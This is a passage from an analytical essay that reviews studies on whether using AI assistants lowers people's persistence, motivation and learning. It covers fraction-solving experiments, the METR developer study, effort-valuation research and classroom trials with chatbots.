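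The groups' different instructions make this harder to interpret. In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues encouraged the chatbot group to use the chatbot, and strongly encouraged the other group to use pen and paper and take their time. Some people in the group without a chatbot probably reached the test with their working from earlier problems still on paper in front of them. In the reading experiment, too, only the people without a chatbot were told to take their time. That advice alone might make people less inclined to skip. The first experiment's instructions didn't include it, but that experiment had the uneven exclusions.

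### What happens right after a sudden change

Only the chatbot group also had to change how it worked when the test began. Its members had been typing requests and reading replies and now had to start calculating, while people who had worked alone carried on as before. It takes a little while to settle into a new way of working. In the second experiment, a sidebar disappeared for both groups, so they saw the same change on the screen, but only the chatbot group had to do something different.

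If this adjustment caused the gap, the gap should close after a few problems, but three test problems are too few to show whether it does. Liu and colleagues could have tested this by giving both groups several unaided warm-up problems first, or by making the test ten minutes longer.

The flyingpenguin blog post *Skinner's AI* takes this objection further. It compares the chatbot to a vending machine that gives a correct answer every time and then stops without warning. The post argues that Liu and colleagues measured people's reaction to losing the chatbot and mistook it for a loss of ability. It adds that everyday AI use is rarely like this, because answers vary in quality and nobody takes the tool away halfway through a task.

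The objection is partly right. Performance in the first minutes after a tool disappears is a poor guide to what someone can do, and the experiments can't distinguish a brief reaction from a lasting change. But the comparison with Skinner's animals is loose. An animal that stops getting food for pressing a lever gradually stops pressing it. The equivalent here would be that people stop asking the chatbot, which they could no longer do anyway. The change was in how often they tried to solve fractions, and Skinner's theory doesn't obviously predict that. Giving the chatbot the solutions made less difference than the post suggests, because an ordinary chatbot can solve these problems too.

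Even a brief reaction could matter to someone whose tools often fail. If the analyst's assistant goes down three hours before her forecast is due, her first reaction affects whether she finishes it. But her boss is waiting for the forecast, whereas the participants got the same payment whatever they scored, so skipping let them finish sooner and earn more per hour. Both groups had this incentive, so it doesn't explain the gap between them, but it does mean that a slight difference in mood or confidence could have led someone to skip.

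The results would have been easier to interpret if Liu and colleagues had offered a randomly chosen half of each group a dollar for every test problem they solved. If the chatbot group had caught up when paid, its lower scores without pay would have reflected less willingness, not less ability. If its paid members had still solved fewer problems, lack of practice would have been the better explanation.

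Nobody tested the participants again the next day or the next week. Liu and colleagues nevertheless write that if a short session has a measurable effect, the effects of daily use over months or years may be profound and hard to reverse. The feedback loop they propose would produce such effects, but the effect of a single session might also disappear overnight, and people who use AI every day might learn to switch easily between working with and without it.

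Liu and colleagues are more careful on one point in the October 2026 revision of the paper, where they warn against treating their results as broad evidence that AI lowers persistence and unaided ability on all tasks. At a minimum, they say, AI takes away the practice through which people build lasting skill. Their experiments support this narrower claim better, but it is about ability rather than persistence. Live Science's *10 minutes is all it takes*, a news report from the same month, mentions the erosion of motivation in its headline, but the concern Grace Liu explains in the article is about skill. She says people who no longer have to struggle may get the right answer today but be less capable on their own later.

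### An open study with the same materials

Anyone can now try a version of the fraction experiment. *Persistence Study Results*, the debrief for an open online study, describes how its author rebuilt the second experiment from materials that Liu and colleagues made public. Participants do three practice problems, then 11 problems with help, then three test problems after the help is removed without warning. The 17 problems, the instructions for each group and the chatbot's greeting all come from the original.

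The new study adds a second random assignment. Before the 11 problems, half of the participants read a short note about how mistakes are a normal and useful part of learning. They write advice for someone who worries about wrong answers, then set themselves a learning goal and plan one specific thing to do when a problem feels hard. The other half read about the history of fractions and do a similar amount of writing on neutral subjects. Combined with the assignment to a chatbot or a panel of tips, this makes four groups.

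If thinking about mistakes for two minutes reduced skipping, that would suggest that persistence on such a short test depends a good deal on mood and context. A high skip rate would then be weaker evidence of lasting damage. But the author notes that such brief exercises usually have small effects, which vary a lot between people.

The study also measures persistence better than the original did. It reports accuracy only for problems that people answered, so a skip no longer also counts as a wrong answer. It uses the practice problems to test how well initial skill predicts skipping. It ends with optional problems, which show how many people continue when they don't have to.

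The author calls the project a demonstration and "not a serious replication", and asks people not to treat its results as evidence for or against the original. The tentative goal is 800 participants, but they are volunteers for a study about persistence, so they may be unusually persistent. The study also reuses the original problems and instructions, including the repeated sum and the advice about pen and paper. Even a much larger study with these materials would not show whether people skip problems because they are unwilling or because they are out of practice.

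### Less motivated but more in control

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked how people felt about working alone, which the evidence above doesn't show. Their paper, *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation*, reports four online experiments with 3,562 people. The tasks were ordinary office work, such as writing a Facebook post, brainstorming ideas, drafting an email and reviewing a subordinate's performance.

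In the experiment, some participants did one task with ChatGPT and then a second without it, while others did both tasks alone (Braun, *AI can immediately boost worker productivity*, 2025). After each task, participants rated their sense of control, motivation and boredom (Dataconomy, *Is your super helpful generative AI partner secretly making your job boring*, 2025). Independent judges scored the quality of the work.

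People did better work with ChatGPT. For example, their performance reviews were longer and more analytical, and their emails were warmer. The advantage disappeared when they did the second task without ChatGPT. Dataconomy reports that in some cases they did slightly worse on it than people who had never used AI.

When people went from working with ChatGPT to working alone, their intrinsic motivation fell by 11% and their boredom rose by 20%, averaged across the studies. These figures come from the researchers' article for managers, republished as the American Association for Physician Leadership's *Research*. People who did both tasks alone stayed about the same, so tiredness or a dull second task can't be the whole explanation. The people who had used ChatGPT also felt more in control once they were working alone.

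The rise in people's sense of control is hard to explain if AI simply leaves them feeling helpless. Wu and colleagues think that ChatGPT takes over the most demanding parts of a task, which are often the parts that make it interesting, and that people then feel less responsible for the result. When people return to working alone, they regain a sense of control but don't enjoy the work as much as before.

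An 11% fall in motivation could mean either that ChatGPT made the first task more motivating or that using it made the later solo task less motivating. Suppose people rate their motivation out of 7 and normally give writing alone a 5. If using ChatGPT raises this to 5.6 and it returns to 5 when they work alone, it has fallen by 11%, but they are as motivated to work alone as they ever were. If they rate the task with ChatGPT 5 and the solo task 4.45, motivation has also fallen by 11%, but in this case using AI has lowered their motivation for the work that followed. The fall is the same size in both cases, so telling them apart requires comparing how the two groups rated the second task.

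Even the more worrying version would concern intrinsic motivation, not willingness to work hard. A participant who found the second email dull may have worked as hard on it as anyone else, and the quality of the solo work suggests that most people kept trying. The ratings don't measure how soon someone would have quit a difficult task or how much extra pay they would have wanted to do it.

In one way, these experiments are more relevant than the fraction problems to the worry about AI and hard work. Liu and colleagues tested people on the same kind of problem that the chatbot had just been solving. Wu and colleagues moved people to a different task, so their results bear on whether using AI for one thing affects how people approach another. But the second task was also a short piece of everyday office work. For the analyst, this is like having the assistant write one email and then finding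 the next one tedious to write herself. The experiments didn't test whether she would also put less effort into finding out why profits fell in the northern stores, and the team's warnings about long-term disengagement and burnout go well beyond what a single change of task can show.

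## Why work without the tool may feel harder or less worthwhile

Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why some people might give up sooner after using AI, though they tested neither. People may come to regard the AI's speed as normal, so that working alone feels slow. They may also lose track of what they can do by themselves. A third possible explanation comes from older research, which found that animals and children work harder after being rewarded for hard work. People who use AI often get the reward without doing the hard work.

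These explanations differ in what would restore the analyst's willingness to work hard after she loses her AI assistant. If she has got used to ten-minute forecasts, a few weeks without the assistant should be enough. If she doubts her own ability, she needs to build a forecast alone to see that she can. If effort no longer brings rewards, someone has to start rewarding it again.

### A new sense of what is normal

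A reference point is the amount of time or effort a person has come to see as normal for a task. The analyst's Monday forecast used to take three hours, which seemed normal to her. After six months with the assistant, she expects it to take ten minutes, so three hours feels like a burden. Liu and colleagues compare this to how people get used to better living conditions and stop noticing them.

In the earlier model of her choice, the cost of unaided effort was c_u. One simple way to add a reference point is

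c_u = e + k(e − r), when e is greater than r

where e is the effort the task takes, r is the effort she thinks of as normal and k is how much she minds the excess. If the forecast takes 3 units and she regards 3 as normal, c_u is 3. If the assistant lowers r to 0.5 and k is 0.4, c_u rises to 4, although the spreadsheet is no harder and she is as good at it as ever.

Studies of physical tasks offer some support for this. *Asymmetric valuation of gains and losses in effort-based decision making* (2019) suggests that people weigh an increase in effort more heavily than a decrease, and that the level of effort they compare against shifts. This might explain why people in another laboratory practised an arm movement that took less energy but then returned to the more tiring one. If mental work is similar, people would be slow to adopt a labour-saving tool but would strongly resist giving it up.

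There is also evidence that mental work can feel harder when people expect it to be unpleasant, even if the work itself hasn't changed. In an experiment by Yazdanpanah and colleagues, included in Lewis's (2026) digest of recent psychology papers, *Inside the Mind*, 111 people solved puzzles by rotating a shape in their minds. Before each puzzle, they saw how unpleasant ten other people had supposedly found it. The ratings were random, but participants found the puzzles more unpleasant after seeing bad ratings. They also learned less from experiences that contradicted the ratings than from those that agreed, so a false expectation could last.

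But people's sense of how much effort is normal may be easier to raise than to lower. Lewis also includes 12 studies by Zohar and Inzlicht, in which 1,957 people chose repeatedly between a hard task and an easy one. Those who heard that earlier participants had usually chosen the hard task chose it more often themselves. Those who heard that others had usually chosen the easy task still worked somewhat more than people who heard nothing. Hearing about other people's effort on an unrelated task made no difference. Zohar and Inzlicht co-wrote *Against frictionless AI* with a third researcher, so they probably weren't hoping for these results. However, the studies tested the influence of other people's choices, and the analyst's own ten-minute Mondays may influence her more than what strangers do.

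A rival theory does not require any change in what the analyst regards as normal. It holds that work feels effortful because of what a person gives up to do it. *When do we experience effort?* (2026) illustrates this with someone who reads a difficult book for a book club when they could be watching television. The paper also raises the objection that half an hour later the book may be gripping and no longer feel like work, even though television is just as attractive as before. The theory is therefore incomplete, but it makes a useful prediction. Building the forecast by hand should feel worse while the assistant is available and better as soon as it breaks down, because the analyst is no longer passing up an easier way. If her reference point had shifted instead, the work would still feel worse after the breakdown.

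*AI-Augmented Inquiry and Regulation in Hybrid Systems* (2026), a theoretical paper, describes the same gradual change in what people regard as normal effort. It cites experiments by Liu and colleagues in support, but Liu and colleagues offered the reference point only as a possible explanation. In the only relevant measurement so far, from experiments by Yu and colleagues, people who had just done two tasks with a chatbot did not expect unaided work to be significantly more demanding than other people did.

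By varying only the AI's speed, researchers could test whether a shifted reference point makes people give up sooner. Two groups would get identical answers, one instantly and the other after a minute's wait, and then both would work without the AI. If the group that got instant answers gave up no sooner than the other, a shifted reference point would be an unlikely cause.

### The developers who kept tasks back

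The most striking evidence from ordinary work is a side result of a study of how much AI speeds up experienced programmers. METR (2026), an organization that studies the capabilities of AI systems, recruited 57 developers of open-source software, whose code anyone can use and modify. Before each task on their own projects, the developers submitted a description, and METR randomly allowed or banned AI for that task. The study began in August 2025 and covered more than 800 tasks.

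In February 2026, METR reported that its results were unreliable because developers were avoiding working without AI. More developers than before declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Some were less likely to finish a task if METR had banned AI for it, and one finished none of those tasks. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after becoming "more used to taking an Uber".

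That comparison sounds like a shifted reference point. METR attributes the change mainly to developers now expecting AI to save them more time. One developer said they avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour in its first study to $50 in this one, which it thinks probably put people off.

The cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour could lead a developer to make that choice even if they were no less willing to work. Suppose they value an hour of free time at $100. If they hold the task back, they can do it with AI in two unpaid hours, using $200 worth of their time. If they submit it, it is equally likely to take two hours or 20, an average of 11. At $50 an hour, they lose $50 for each of those hours, or $550 in total, which is more than $200, so holding the task back is the better choice. At $150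 an hour, they gain $550, so submitting it is better.

Developers may have overestimated the savings. On the tasks they submitted, METR estimated that AI reduced working time by 18% for those who had been in the first study and by 4% for newcomers, and neither figure was clearly different from zero. But developers held back the tasks where they expected AI to help most, so the true saving could be much larger. Even if they overestimated the saving, they were avoiding what they thought was wasted time.

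The study also can't distinguish a lasting change in willingness from a preference for the easier option, because AI was still available. A developer could hold back a task and do it with AI the same afternoon. To detect a change in willingness, METR would have needed to record how much developers wanted to be paid for a job that AI couldn't speed up, both before and after they started using AI heavily.

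The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* (2026) gives a simpler explanation for why METR couldn't repeat its study, which is that developers refused to work without AI. The article doesn't mention the cut in pay or METR's own explanation. METR thinks the avoidance affected only a minority of developers and tasks, though those developers may have included the keenest users of AI.

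### Not knowing what one can do alone

Liu and colleagues' second suggestion is that AI can keep people from learning what they are capable of. People learn this partly by struggling with something and succeeding, which they can't do if the AI always helps first.

This could make the analyst give up early even if her skill and her dislike of effort haven't changed. In the earlier example, building a forecast by hand was worth 4 to her because she had a 70% chance of getting it right. If she believes her chance is only 40%, it seems worth only 1, and if she believes it is below 30%, she won't see any point in trying. Her boss would think she had become lazy, when she was only underestimating her ability.

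Shao and Wang (2026) explain in *Generative AI an academic equalizer?* that self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can perform a particular task, affects how much effort they make and how long they persevere. *AI-Augmented Inquiry and Regulation in Hybrid Systems* adds that successes after a struggle are a main source of motivation, and that these successes become rarer when people can get good results with little effort.

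People's beliefs about themselves can change how difficult a task they choose. In one of the papers that Lewis includes, Mlynski and colleagues persuaded some of their 442 participants that mental work is energizing and others that it drains a limited supply of willpower. The first group then chose harder arithmetic problems than the second group. These beliefs were about stamina rather than ability.

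It is much less clear that AI lowers people's confidence. *The generative paradox* (2026) describes two studies by Fernandes and colleagues in which 698 people solved logic problems with AI. They got more right than they would have without it, but they thought they had done much better than they had. People who overrate themselves should be more inclined to try a hard problem alone, at least until they get stuck. Misjudging their own ability could therefore make people persist either more or less. Anyone who uses it to explain quitting needs to show that people underestimate what they can do alone. Fernandes and colleagues' result doesn't settle whether they do, because it concerns how well people thought they had done with help.

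The simplest check is to ask people, just before the AI disappears for good, how many of the next ten problems they expect to solve alone. If those who had used AI gave up sooner even though they predicted their scores as accurately as everyone else, misjudging their own ability couldn't be the reason. In a stronger test, researchers would show a random half of the AI users that they can solve such problems, perhaps by giving them a few they are almost certain to get right. If that half still gave up as often as the other, the result would also count against the explanation.

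### How effort becomes worth something

In *The Effort Paradox*, Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola (2018) argue that people and other animals value effort even though they dislike it. Effort makes the result seem more valuable, and people sometimes choose an activity because it is hard. People who climb mountains or run ultramarathons, for example, would not be satisfied with a lift to the top or the finish line. *Effort paradox redux*, an updated account by Inzlicht, Campbell and Saunders, still describes effort as both disliked and valued.

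Some researchers think there is no real paradox because people avoid wasted effort, not effort itself, Neuroscience News reports. They argue that people prefer the easier option only when both options bring the same reward. They also point out that from about the age of six, children smile more after succeeding at something difficult than at something easy. *The role of objective and subjective effort costs in voluntary task choice* (2021) suggests that some people who choose the harder of two tasks may do so because they find it less difficult than others do. Most participants strongly preferred the easy task, and how much the hard task slowed a person down helped predict whether they would choose it.

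A person could also learn to like effort. In 1992 the psychologist Robert Eisenberger proposed a theory of "learned industriousness", in which effort that regularly leads to a reward becomes rewarding in itself. *The pleasure of effort* (Kraus, Mlynski and colleagues, 2025) describes the early evidence that rats and children rewarded for a hard task later worked harder and persisted longer than those rewarded for an easy one.

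Clay, Mlynski and colleagues (2022) tested the idea on adults in *Rewarding cognitive effort increases the intrinsic value of mental labor*. In the laboratory, 121 people spent about 15 minutes on the kind of memory task that Westbrook and colleagues used to put a price on effort, in versions that required remembering items from one, two or three steps back. After every round, they received between 1 and 60 cents. One group's payment depended on how difficult the round was and how hard their hearts were working, which the researchers used as a measure of effort. The other group received random amounts, and neither group knew how the payments were set.

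Everyone then did arithmetic without pay or feedback, choosing from five levels of difficulty. People who had been paid for their effort chose an average level of 3.10, compared with 2.87 for those paid at random. The difference was small, and it was statistically significant only after Clay and colleagues accounted for how good at maths people thought they were.

They repeated the experiment online with 1,457 people in five samples, this time basing payments on difficulty alone. The difference was clear in only two samples, but combining all five gave a Cohen's d of 0.22, a small effect that is unlikely to be due to chance. Both groups were equally accurate at any given level of difficulty, so the group that chose harder problems wasn't just better at arithmetic, and the choice of problems comes close to measuring willingness alone.

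Kraus and colleagues used a similar procedure with 194 people to find out whether they enjoyed the effort. Electrodes recorded activity in the muscle that pulls the mouth into a smile. People who had previously earned money for effort showed more activity in this muscle after finishing an unpaid arithmetic problem, especially a hard one.

Neither experiment involved AI, so applying the results to it takes care. The analyst who gets praised for a ten-minute forecast is roughly like a child rewarded for an easy task. But she may also be praised for hard work, such as finding out why profits fell in the northern stores. The theory predicts that she will become less industrious only if the assistant takes over most of the work that used to reward her effort. If it leaves her with more work of that kind, she could become more industrious.

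The results are harder to apply to AI because Clay and colleagues compared pay for effort with random pay and had no group without training. Paying for effort may have taught one group to like it, or random pay may have taught the other not to bother, and the experiments don't show how much each contributed to the difference between the groups. The second possibility matters more for AI, because someone who gets a good answer however little they try is learning that effort makes no difference.

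Most jobs pay for results rather than effort. Clay and colleagues point out that this can teach people to avoid hard tasks, since those are the ones they are most likely to fail. On this view, workplaces were already discouraging effort before AI assistants existed. An earlier study that Kraus and colleagues mention compared pay for effort with pay for performance and again found that pay for effort led people to choose harder tasks, but the effect was weaker.

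To test directly whether AI undoes this learning, researchers could pay two groups for correct answers and let only one group get them from an AI. Both groups would then choose the difficulty of some unpaid arithmetic problems. If they chose the same levels, the theory's prediction about AI would have failed.

### The argument against frictionless AI

In *Against frictionless AI*, Zohar and colleagues build on this research to predict what will happen when people no longer need to try. Their paper is an argument rather than an experiment, and most of the studies of effort it draws on are unrelated to AI.

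Zohar and colleagues start from the idea that effort gives work its meaning. A hiker and someone who takes the chairlift reach the same summit, but only the hiker can feel proud of getting there. They cite research by Campbell, Wang and Inzlicht in which people found even a pointless task more purposeful when it was harder. People also wanted as much money for their own mediocre writing as for more polished AI writing.

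When people are rewarded for the process and not just the product, they learn to value work and persevere, which is called learned industriousness. Easy results interrupt this learning. The proposed result is a vicious cycle, which may set in as people's own efforts look weaker beside the AI's.

Zohar and colleagues worry more about students than about people who have already learned to persevere, because students may never learn to if they rely on AI from the start. They compare this with schools that still make pupils show their working even though everyone has a calculator.

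Zohar and colleagues argue that the relationship between effort and meaning follows an inverted U: a moderate amount of effort makes work more meaningful, and too much is overwhelming. Whether AI does harm therefore depends on how hard a person already finds the work. If a new analyst is overwhelmed by broken formulas, an assistant that fixes half of them might make her work more rewarding. If she finds building a forecast a satisfying puzzle, the same assistant might make it dull. Zohar and colleagues worry that AI will remove too much effort, but the inverted U alone can't show how often that happens.

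Finding hard work meaningful is also different from being willing to do it, because someone can admire hard work and still avoid it. There is evidence that people say they prefer an easy life but rate lives of effort as more desirable and more admirable.

A vicious cycle can also level off. Suppose the analyst hands ten hours of work a month to the assistant, and the resulting loss of motivation leads her to hand over two more. If those two lead to another 0.4, and so on in the same proportion, the total settles at 12.5 hours. The cycle continues until she has nothing left to hand over only if each hour handed over leads to at least one more. The case for alarm depends on how much additional work she hands over for each hour, which Zohar and colleagues do not estimate.

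*Made in the Image of the Creator?* (2026) compared how people felt about creative work they had done alone and with AI. On average, they rated their intrinsic motivation at 4.93 for work done alone and 4.08 for AI-assisted work, a medium-sized difference. They were also less driven by outside rewards when using AI, but that difference was less than half as large. The result supports the claim that AI takes away some of what makes creative work enjoyable, but it doesn't show that people enjoy working alone any less after using AI.

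In *When AI Does the Work*, Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026) showed 3,628 people in the United States and the Netherlands three slogans for a campaign to get people to drink more water. Everyone saw the same slogans, but a random half were told that an AI had written them, and the rest that a human professional had. Participants could then offer a slogan of their own. Those in the AI group were 3.4 percentage points less likely to do so, a relative drop of about 13%, and found the task very slightly less meaningful.

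Participants thought the slogans were worse when they believed an AI had written them, so they can't have been discouraged by a machine that made their own efforts look inadequate. Perhaps they thought the organizers didn't care much about the campaign, or that nobody would value a human contribution. The drop also came mostly from the Dutch sample. Nikolova and colleagues point to an earlier experiment by Abel and Johnson that found the opposite, with people working longer on a follow-up reading task after seeing an AI label.

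### Students who report more motivation

Studies of students often find that AI makes them more motivated. Shao and Wang had 200 science and engineering undergraduates write an academic introduction, some with the chatbot DeepSeek and the rest with traditional support. Those who used DeepSeek reported more intrinsic motivation and more confidence in their scientific writing, and the difference was larger among students with lower grades. Shao and Wang also cite systematic reviews and meta-analyses of earlier studies, in which AI-supported courses tended to raise motivation.

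Survey results are similar. In *The impact of generative artificial intelligence on academic development of Chinese students* (2026), 65% of humanities and social science students said AI had increased their motivation to learn, 22% reported almost no change and 13% a decline. Students who like AI may credit it for their motivation too, and the researchers didn't observe how they studied. But the result makes it hard to argue that AI leaves most of its users feeling less motivated.

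The inverted U could reconcile these results with the lower motivation for AI-assisted creative work. Many undergraduates, particularly weaker ones, find academic writing overwhelming, so help may make it easy enough to enjoy. People doing creative work they chose for themselves may already enjoy its level of difficulty, so help would make it too easy. This explanation is a guess made after seeing the results. A proper test would vary task difficulty and the amount of help separately.

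A more basic limitation is that most of this evidence concerns motivation while students have the tool. Shao and Wang asked about motivation and confidence after the assisted task, and they acknowledge that the confidence may depend on the AI's support. A student might feel capable of writing an introduction with DeepSeek but dread writing one without it. The questionnaires also don't always measure interest in the work. *Evolution of University Students' AI Dependency and Creativity* (2026) includes interest in AI technology in its measure of intrinsic motivation, so a student who was bored by the essay but fascinated by the chatbot could get a high score.

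Novelty may also account for part of the enthusiasm. Nikolova and colleagues mention an experiment by Noy and Zhang in which access to ChatGPT made people more satisfied with their jobs, but the improvement was gone two weeks later.

The boredom that Wu and colleagues found when people went back to working alone may also be short-lived. *Creating a model of cross-task motivation* (2023), a review of how one task affects the next, describes research by Shin and Grant in which a moderately interesting task made people more interested in the next one, but a very interesting task made the next one seem dull by comparison. If ChatGPT made later work seem dull in this way, someone who wrote an email alone as their first task the next morning might find it no duller than they used to.

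## What students learn when AI answers are available

Students who enjoy working with AI may still learn little from it. The fraction experiments by Liu and colleagues did not show whether people skipped problems because they were less willing to try or because they had missed some practice. Research on students provides more evidence about missed practice, because students practise for months and then take exams without help.

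### How practice builds skill

Psychologists distinguish performance, which is how well someone does during practice or just after it, from learning, which is the lasting change that lets them do the same thing weeks later or in a new situation. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) reviews experiments in which one changed without the other. In a 1930 experiment, rats wandered through a maze for ten days without a reward and made as many wrong turns as rats that were never rewarded. When food appeared at the end of the maze on the eleventh day, their errors fell almost at once to the level of rats that had found food there every day, which showed that they had been learning the maze during the unrewarded days.

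The reverse matters more for AI, because people can also do well in practice and learn very little. In *The Shuffling of Mathematics Practice Problems Boosts Learning* (2007), Rohrer and Taylor had students practise finding the volumes of solids such as a truncated cone. Some practised one type of problem at a time, while others got the types in mixed order. A week later, students with mixed practice solved 63% of new problems and the others 20%, as Bjork and Bjork report in *Making Things Hard on Yourself, But in a Good Way* (2011). Someone who works through ten truncated cones in a row never has to decide which formula applies, so practice goes smoothly, but on the test they have to choose the formula themselves.

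Bjork and Bjork explain such results by proposing that each memory has two strengths. Retrieval strength is how easily the memory comes to mind now, and storage strength is how firmly it connects to other things a person knows. Performance at any moment depends only on retrieval strength, which is high just after someone reads a solution and then fades. Storage strength slows this fading. It grows most when a person has to work to recall the memory, and hardly at all when the memory is still fresh. This is why testing oneself usually works better than rereading, and spreading study over several days works better than cramming.

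A desirable difficulty is an obstacle during practice that slows performance now but improves memory or skill later. It is desirable only if the learner knows enough to overcome it. A beginner who has no idea how to start a problem gains little by staring at it. Some difficulties help nobody. *Does Memory Accessibility Affect How Much We Learn from Studying?* gives the example of multitasking, which makes studying harder and impairs learning. AI could therefore help or hurt students, depending on which difficulties it removes.

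Mistakes can also be useful if someone corrects them. *Can we learn from errors?* reports an experiment in which people who tried to recall a sentence and then saw the correct version fixed more of their errors than people who only reread the sentence. Without the correction, trying to recall the sentences left people with more false memories. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* adds that learners need to see the correct answer, since hearing only that they were wrong doesn't help much. They remember a correction especially well if they had been confident in the mistake. A chatbot can show and explain the correct answer, so it could give excellent feedback to a student who has already tried the problem, but a student who asks for the answer first has no mistake to correct.

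Learners often don't notice which kind of practice is working. In another experiment that Bjork and Bjork describe, people studied paintings by 12 artists to learn their styles. Most learned more when the artists' works were mixed together, but most thought they had learned more by seeing one artist at a time. According to *Metacognitive Management of Attention in Online Learning*, people can feel difficulty but not how much they are learning, so they take difficulty as a bad sign and choose easier, less effective ways to study.

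### A chatbot in maths class

Research on AI in education often measures only performance. Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, criticize a review of 69 studies that set out to measure learning but reported a large improvement in "academic performance". They think most of the improvement reflected immediate success on the task.

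*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized experiment that measured students' performance both with AI and without it. The experiment involved nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Each class had four 90-minute sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students worked on practice problems, and then they closed their books and laptops and took an exam. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

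Some classes practised with only their notes and textbook. Others also had an open chatbot, based on OpenAI's GPT-4, that would give them the answer. A third group had a version of the chatbot that gave hints but withheld the full solution. The scores below, shown out of 100, come from an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. Each AI group's score is the no-AI group's average plus the estimated difference from it.

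| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score without help |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Open chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Students with the open chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than students who had only a textbook, but 17% lower on the exam. The exam loss was a small effect (Cohen's d of about 0.2): 5.4 points out of 100, with a plausible range of about 1 to 10. The 17% looks large partly because exam scores were low in every group. The chatbot that gave hints more than doubled practice scores, but students who used it did no better on the exam than the textbook group. A teacher could not have told from practice scores alone how much each group had learned.

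Many students seem to have copied the chatbot's answers. The most common message to the open chatbot was "What is the answer?" When Bastani and colleagues repeatedly asked it this about the practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time. Its arithmetic errors lowered students' practice scores about as much as its reasoning errors did, even though high school students should be able to catch mistakes in arithmetic. Its reasoning errors had no clear effect on students' scores on the matching exam problems, so students probably hadn't learned the faulty methods. A current model would make far fewer mistakes, but students might still do worse on the exam, since the main problem seems to have been that they didn't work through the practice problems themselves.

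The exam counted towards students' grades, so they had a good reason to keep trying, unlike the participants in the fraction experiments, whose pay didn't depend on their scores. This makes it more likely that the students' lower scores reflect reduced ability rather than reduced willingness. But the exam came straight after practice, so the lower scores may partly be due to the sudden change to working alone. The exam also couldn't measure how much students would have remembered weeks later. Students who had used the open chatbot didn't think they had learned less.

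### What students remember later

*The critical-thinking paradox in generative AI-integrated learning* (Lin and Al-Hada, 2026) describes a randomized trial with a much longer delay. Business students studied unfamiliar material either with ChatGPT or by traditional methods and took a surprise test 45 days later. Those who had used ChatGPT scored 57.5% and the others 68.5%, a Cohen's d of 0.68. However, only 85 of the 120 enrolled students took the test, according to *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026). The ChatGPT group had also spent less time studying, which may account for some of the difference.

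In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave both groups the same amount of time and found the opposite. They asked 211 undergraduates to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it within 35 minutes. They let a randomly chosen group use AI, and about 70% of that group did. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, this group scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the other students, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, and they also wrote better essays without AI.

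The time limit may explain part of the disagreement. Nobody could leave early, so students who saved time on writing had little reason not to spend it learning, and those with AI spent a larger share of their time reading and searching. The task also differed, because a student could let AI do some of the writing and still learn the facts and ideas on the test. In the Turkish maths classes, solving the problems was the practice, so a student who had AI solve them did not practise the skill the exam tested.

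How students used AI may also matter. Most AI users mainly asked it for explanations, and they did better than students without access on both tests. Students who mainly had it write for them produced better essays at the time, but not when they wrote alone a week later. This last result is weak because only 9% of AI users, probably fewer than ten people, were in that group.

In a randomized trial in a university course on mathematical proofs, early access to AI had no clear effect on midterm scores. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) reports that 75 students got early access to an AI chatbot and feedback on their homework, while 78 had to wait. Early access raised homework scores by 2.6 points. On the next midterm, which everyone took without AI, the two groups averaged 70.0 and 71.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

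### Homework before and after ChatGPT

Students usually decide for themselves how long to study. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) examined whether students now study less, using records from ALEKS, an online maths program with more than four million students a year. They analysed the time students spent in 3.2 million learning interactions between 2015 and 2025, in courses from Grade 5 (age 10 or 11) to college algebra.

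The researchers couldn't see whether a student had a chatbot open, so they compared two types of problem. A word problem, such as one about mixing two liquids, is all text, so a student can paste it into a chatbot and copy the answer back within seconds. A graph problem requires the student to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen, which makes it much harder to give to a chatbot. If students were using AI to avoid the work, they should have spent less time on word problems after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but as long as before on graph problems.

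Rismanchian and colleagues estimated the difference with this equation:

Y_jq = δ_j + τ_q + β(S_j × T_q) + u_jq

Y_jq is the average logarithm of the time students spent on topic j in quarter q. δ_j accounts for some topics always taking longer than others. τ_q captures anything that changes the time spent on all topics in a given quarter, such as a weaker group of students or a change to the software. S_j is 1 for word problems and 0 for graph problems. T_q is 0 before ChatGPT's release and then rises by one each quarter. The last term, u_jq, is the variation that the other terms don't explain.

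The number of interest is β, the extra change per quarter in the time spent on word problems. If students start taking 10% less time on everything, τ_q falls and β stays at zero. If they take 10% less time on word problems alone, β becomes negative.

College students' time on word problems fell by about 2.8% per quarter relative to their time on graph problems (β = −0.0284). After eleven quarters, it was about 73% of what it would have been if it had kept pace (e^(11 × −0.0284) ≈ 0.73). A word problem that would otherwise have taken four minutes would take slightly under three.

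| Students | Change in time on word problems relative to graph problems | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Grade 5 | −1.3% | −8.8% to +6.7% |
| Middle school | −9.0% | −14.9% to −2.9% |
| High school | −31.3% | −37.3% to −25.4% |
| College | −26.9% | −34.2% to −19.0% |

The pattern by age fits AI use, since older students do more of their work alone and can use chatbots more freely. FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* reports that the researchers think some students pull down the average time by spending only seconds on each word problem. For example, if solving a problem takes four minutes and copying an answer takes 30 seconds, students who copied 15% of the answers and solved the rest would lower the average in the equation by 27%, which is the whole decline among college students.

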